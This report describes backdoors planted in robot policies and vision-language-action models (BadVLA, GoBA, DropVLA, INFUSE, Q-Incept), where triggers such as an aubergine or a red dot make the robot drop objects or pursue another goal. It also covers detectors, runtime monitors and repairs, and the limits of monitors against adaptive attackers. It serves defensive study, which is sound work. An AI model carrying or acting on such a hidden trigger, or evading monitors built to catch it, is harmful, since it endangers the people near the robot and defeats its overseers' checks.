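| ISO 13482, personal care robots | Main concern | Not the main concern | Published |
| Machinery Regulation | Covered | Covered, without naming training data | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
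| AI Act, Article 15 | Covered | Covers data and model poisoning by name | Matching rules for machinery due by 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. According to a UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in machinery counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine is of a type that needs outside assessment, including types whose makers can avoid the assessment by following recognised standards. The UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

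EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects safety. It is less clear whether a policy that only drives the robot would count. The legal definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, which seems to cover a policy that could make the robot accelerate into someone. But a manufacturer that fits a reliable protective stop could argue that the policy's failure no longer endangers anyone. That argument would be reasonable for collisions, but it would also exempt the policy from the rules on poisoned data, even though the stop would not prevent a robot from supplying the wrong medicine or an attack from halting a hall full of vehicles.

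## Finding or removing a hidden behaviour

Protective stops can't prevent every kind of harm, so a developer also needs a way to find the backdoor, which ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance once in every 100,000 hours of normal operation. The chance of meeting it at least once in 1,000 hours of testing is

1 − e^(−1,000/100,000) ≈ 1 per cent

To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering the trigger, a tester would need to drive one robot non-stop for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would encounter the same trigger about once every ten days, so customers would probably come across the backdoor before the tester did. An attacker can also bring the trigger to a robot rather than wait for one to encounter it by chance.

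Testers can also try to guess the trigger. Showing the robot a few hundred mugs, balloons and printed codes takes little effort and might expose a backdoor triggered by a common object. But a patch of 16 by 16 black or white pixels can have 2²⁵⁶ patterns, a number with 78 digits. A policy usually responds to near-matches as well, so a guess doesn't have to be exact, but no list of guesses could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The alternative is to examine the trained model.

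### What TrojAI found in trained models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models when the inspector can't see the training data. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), evaluators trained many models, some with backdoors, and gave research teams a portion of the full set to learn from. The teams then submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models they had kept secret.

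The main measure was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual patterns in a network's weights without running the network. A classifier learns which combinations of statistics, such as the average and largest weight in each layer, are typical of backdoored models. The order of the weights can cause errors, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units arranged differently. Sorting the weights first raised one method's score on small image classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87.

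Weight analysis is fast, but it must be trained on example models, and it works less well on large networks. A large network doing a simple task has many weights that barely affect its output, so the changes that make up a backdoor can be hard to find among them.

In *trigger inversion*, a program searches for a change to the input that would push the model towards a certain output. A suspiciously effective change may be a trigger. This method takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

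Either method can raise false alarms on clean models. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. The programme calls these weaknesses "natural trojans". Robots are harder still to check, because a small object in the picture often should change what the robot does. If a search finds a patch that makes the robot brake, the patch may only look like an obstacle.

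The results for reinforcement learning agents were good. The programme used the simulated worlds from the Johns Hopkins study described earlier, and that study's researchers were among the programme's evaluators.

| Simulated task | Trigger | Detectors counted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava squares | A cross made of lava squares | 19 | 0.989 |
| Remembering an object along a corridor | A pattern of wall colours | 17 | 0.947 |
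| Driving a robot car to a target | Blocks in set positions around the car | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages include only detectors that met a performance threshold. The networks were also small, and none processed camera images. In the lava task, one weight-analysis method had 222 example agents to learn from and scored 0.89. A company that has downloaded a single robot policy has no such collection, and training hundreds of large models to create one would cost too much. To make the problem more realistic, later rounds of the programme gave teams far fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored model.

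Detectors were less accurate on more competent agents. In the car task, they correctly classified about 94 per cent of the agents with lower success rates but only 84 per cent of those with the highest, and the corridor task showed a similar gap. An attacker who preserves clean performance may therefore also make the backdoor harder to find.

The programme did not test vision-language-action models. These contain large language models, for which detection was weakest. In an October 2024 round on instruction-following language models, the detectors scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because they accept so many possible inputs.

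When backdoors are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly clean policies. Suppose one downloaded policy in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of clean policies. Only about one in 112 flagged policies would have a backdoor. A developer could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a backdoor.

### Early defences for reinforcement learning

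A defender can clean the policy's observations instead of inspecting the policy itself, as Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022 in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. The defender first records observations in a place known to be free of triggers and finds the main ways they vary. During operation, a program keeps only those kinds of variation in each new observation before passing it to the policy.

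Suppose, for example, that an observation is two numbers that are always equal in ordinary scenes, such as (3, 3) or (5, 5). A trigger turns (3, 3) into (4, 2). The program replaces this with the nearest pair of equal numbers, (3, 3), which removes the trigger. A proof shows that the cleaned policy performs nearly as well as it would without a trigger, but the proof only covers triggers that stand out from ordinary observations in this way.

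*BIRD*, published in 2023 by Chen, Guo and colleagues, applied trigger inversion to reinforcement learning policies that had already been trained. It searches for a pattern that would act as a trigger, uses the result to judge whether the policy has a backdoor, and then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor. The defender needs a clean environment to run the policy in, but no knowledge of the attack.

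Both defences came before Q-Incept, the attack that falsifies the record of which action the agent took. When Rathbun, Oprea and Amato tested input cleaning against Q-Incept, it cut the attack's success to 18 per cent with a plain trigger but failed with a trigger adapted to the defence. A proof about one class of triggers is useful, but a developer can't assume that an attacker will use only triggers from that class.

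### How TMT watches a running model

If inspection before deployment finds nothing, runtime monitoring may still detect when the backdoor activates. *TMT*, published in October 2026, describes a detector for vision-language-action models. The defender needs trusted runs without the trigger and access to the model's internal signals, but does not need an example of the trigger or a clean copy of the model.

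A vision-language-action model turns the picture and the instruction into *tokens*, lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input. It then passes them through a series of layers that each change the numbers. TMT trains two small networks on these numbers while the robot works normally.

The first network learns what ordinary tokens look like. During training, a program mixes the real tokens X with random noise ε in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict ε − X. When the mixture contains no noise, the network has no clue to what ε was. Since the noise averages zero, its best answer is −X. The suspicion score is therefore the average of

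(X + prediction)²

For a familiar token value of 2, the network might predict −1.9, giving a score of 0.01. For an unfamiliar value of 5, it might predict −3, giving a score of 4. The network also receives an average of the tokens from the model's previous decision, which helps it account for what is normal at that point in a task.

The second network learns how the numbers usually change between one layer and the next. Its prediction will be wrong if the model processes a scene in an unusual way, even when the tokens looked ordinary at the start. TMT monitors one pair of neighbouring layers and averages only the largest errors, because averaging over hundreds of normal tokens could hide a trigger that affects only a few.

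The defender sets the alarm levels from trigger-free runs that were not used in training. For the first network, the level is the 99th percentile of each run's highest score, plus a margin. The second network has a similar limit. During operation, TMT checks both scores each time the model makes a decision and raises an alarm if either is too high.

### How well TMT works

The main test used backdoored versions of an improved OpenVLA model in simulation. TMT learned from three tasks and then monitored the model on other tasks. The attacks were BadVLA, which makes the arm fail; GoBA, which gives it another goal; and DropVLA, which opens the gripper. In this test, DropVLA's trigger combined a red dot in the image with the word "carefully" in the instruction.

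| Attack | Triggered runs detected | Ordinary runs with a false alarm | Average delay, in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

A false alarm rate of 8.57 per cent would interrupt a robot that does 100 jobs a day about nine times a day, and its operators might soon switch the detector off. The rate of zero for DropVLA doesn't rule out a true rate of up to roughly 1.2 per cent, because the percentages suggest it is based on only about 250 ordinary runs.

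GoBA is hard to detect because each movement looks normal. An arm that picks up the wrong box reaches, grips and lifts much as it would for the right one. Ten other detection methods did far worse than TMT on this attack. The next best caught 42.9 per cent of triggered runs but also flagged 42.9 per cent of ordinary ones, so it did no better than chance.

The defender doesn't know in advance which pair of layers to monitor, so TMT chooses the pair after the first network has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and a second statistical check has confirmed it. The tests on new tasks therefore assume that the detector has already encountered one triggered run. On those tasks, the first network alone caught only 0.6 per cent of GoBA runs and 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs, and almost all the other detections came from the second network. Until TMT has confirmed a triggered run on a familiar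 task, it would probably miss most attacks of these two kinds on new tasks.

Training the detector on all the tasks in advance avoids much of this problem. Detection then rose to 95.4 per cent for GoBA and 100 per cent for DropVLA, with false alarms in 0.6 and 1.25 per cent of runs respectively. This approach would suit a warehouse robot that repeats a few jobs better than a household robot that gets new instructions every day.

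TMT also worked on a real WidowX arm running the π0.5 model. With an aubergine on the table as the trigger, the arm ignored an instruction to put a carrot in a pot and moved a knife to the middle of the workspace instead. After learning from two tasks, TMT detected every triggered run on two others and raised no false alarms.

The experiment had 30 runs per task, so a method with a perfect result could still miss about one triggered run in 20. The test was also easy. A general method for spotting unfamiliar data, published in 2018, got the same perfect result using only the robot's state, although it caught only 0.6 per cent of GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation. The real-arm result confirms that TMT can run on hardware, but the simulated results are better evidence of how it compares with other methods.

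### Covering up the trigger

After an alarm, the robot can't safely continue its task. Two other methods try to find the suspicious part of the picture and cover it so the robot can carry on. Overlapping groups at Wuhan University developed both.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, start from how uncertain the model is about each part of the image. They calculate this at every layer as

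uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of possible outputs and E is the total evidence the model has gathered for them. In an ordinary scene, the uncertainty varies from place to place. Suppose E is V in one part of the image and 3V in another, which gives uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, they fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05. This unusual evenness is one of the signs that raise TrustVLA's alarm.

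After an alarm, the program looks for small areas of the image that the model's later layers weight unusually heavily. It covers each candidate in turn and recalculates the suspicion score. If covering an area brings the score back to normal, the program fills that area in to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. The area can be at most about 6 per cent of the image. If no candidate works, the robot switches to a fail-safe mode.

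In simulation, TrustVLA detected the trigger in 1,989 of 2,000 runs attacked with BadVLA and in all 2,000 attacked with INFUSE, the backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 ordinary runs for each attack. When the trigger was present, the robot failed every task without TrustVLA, but with it the robot succeeded in 84 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the attack and the group of tasks.

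On a real arm, a purple block used as the trigger cut success to 1 run in 30 on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised success to 15 in 30 for putting strawberries in a bowl and 24 in 30 for stacking blocks. The same backdoored model completed the strawberry task only 17 times in 30 without the trigger, so TrustVLA restored most of the lost performance on that task.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method, called Bera, in *When Attention Betrays*. It compares the model's representation of each part of the image with examples from successful runs and marks the parts outside the normal range. It then keeps only the marked parts that also receive unusually strong attention in the model's deeper layers. A separate network, trained to fill in missing areas of images, rebuilds those parts.

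Bera cut attack success from 90–97 per cent to 3–13 per cent on real robots, across two models and four tasks with 30 trials each. Clean performance fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Even when the attack failed, the robot didn't always complete its task. On one of the models, the robot on average completed its proper task in 74 per cent of triggered trials, obeyed the trigger in 8 per cent, and did neither in the remaining 18 per cent or so.

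Both methods depend on the trigger being a small, separate thing in the picture. Li and colleagues found that a red bottle cap trigger, which suited a scene with a drinks can, was harder to remove than a checkerboard. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to compact visual triggers. Their method also needs access to the model's internal signals, which the seller of a closed model may not provide.

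*TMT* reports that, in tests on new tasks, TrustVLA caught every BadVLA run but only 18 per cent of GoBA runs and 0.4 per cent of DropVLA runs. It also raised false alarms in 51 per cent of the ordinary runs for GoBA. *TMT* presents a competing method, but it reproduced TrustVLA's good result on BadVLA, so a faulty copy of TrustVLA probably does not explain the poor results. BadVLA leaves an obvious trace because its perception module produces abnormal output, but a backdoor that has learned a coherent task from demonstrations may not leave the same trace.

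None of the methods is guaranteed to work against an attacker who knows about it. Fu and colleagues tested their monitor on two backdoored models trained to look normal to it. The monitor still detected all 50 triggered runs of each model, but they do not claim that it works against determined attackers of this kind. Attacks published in November 2026 sharply reduced detection by some monitors.

Covering up part of the picture is also risky, because a program that picks the wrong area may paint clear floor over a real box or a person's foot. Neither study tested this risk on a driving robot. A robot that uses such a method should therefore keep an independent protective stop.

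### Is the alarm early enough?

TMT's delay is a number of decisions, so the delay in seconds depends on how often the model makes one. Take a robot moving at 1 m/s that needs 0.8 m to stop, like the warehouse vehicle in the earlier example. With DropVLA's average delay of 5.68 decisions, it would cover these distances:

| Time between decisions | Delay before the alarm | Travelled before the alarm | Total including the stop |
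|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.8 m | 3.6 m |

If the trigger takes effect 2 m from a wall and the robot doesn't speed up, it stops in time when it makes ten decisions a second but hits the wall when it makes two. Both results use average delays, which exclude the 26 per cent of triggered runs in which TMT raised no alarm.

Against BadVLA and GoBA, TMT usually raised the alarm at the first triggered decision or soon after. That could be fast enough for a moving robot if the software checks the score before sending the command to the motors. TMT's first network needs about 3 milliseconds per check. Some older methods, which run the model repeatedly on altered copies of each picture, were too slow for the real arm.

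How much a delay in detection matters also depends on the attack. In GoBA, the arm has to reach for the wrong object, grip it and carry it, so an alarm after one or two decisions leaves time to intervene. In DropVLA, the gripper opens almost at once, so an alarm five decisions later would come after the object had fallen.

A protective stop protects better against collisions than a detector does, but a detector might flag harmful acts that involve no dangerous movement. Developers can also learn from a detector that the policy has a backdoor, whereas a stop only records that something got too close.

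### Removing a backdoor once the trigger is known

*TMT* also describes a way to retrain a backdoored model without a clean copy. The model still behaves properly when the trigger is absent, so its behaviour in those cases can guide the retraining.

The defender makes two copies of the model. One, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, will become the repaired model. The defender also sets up two versions of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. At each step, the teacher chooses an action from the picture without the trigger, and the simulator carries out that action in both scenes so that they stay alike. The student learns to choose the teacher's action whichever picture it receives. Write T for the teacher's action, S for the student's action without the trigger and S′ for its action with the trigger. Training then minimises

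(S − T)² + (S′ − T)²

The first term preserves the model's normal skills, and the second breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's behaviour.

| Attack | Task success with trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| GoBA | 0.4% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| DropVLA | 0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

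This nearly eliminates the trigger's effect, with little loss of normal performance. But the method uses paired scenes containing the trigger, so the defender must already know what it is. The method can therefore repair a model after an incident, once investigators have worked out from the robot's recordings which object set it off. TrustVLA's search for the suspicious area might help them do that. The repair paper calls its results preliminary and doesn't report whether the method also removes a second backdoor with a different trigger. There is little reason to expect that it would, since the student's retraining doesn't include that trigger.

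Repairs that don't require the trigger have done much worse. Fu and colleagues tested one that resets part of the model's weights. Afterwards, BadVLA's trigger still cut the robot's success rate by 99.9 per cent on average, and INFUSE's cut it by 60 per cent. Another method, which prunes parts of the network, ruined the robot's normal performance.

TrojAI measured repairs with a score that combines both aims. If A is the attack success rate before the repair and A′ the rate after it, and P and P′ are the model's performance on its proper task before and after, then

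fidelity = (A − A′)/A × P′/P

A repair that cuts attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and task performance from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. That may be respectable for an image classifier, but the trigger would still work on a repaired robot one time in five. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is free of the hidden behaviour.

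A developer who confirms a backdoor may do better to discard the model than to repair it, and to train the replacement with a different simulator or different recordings.
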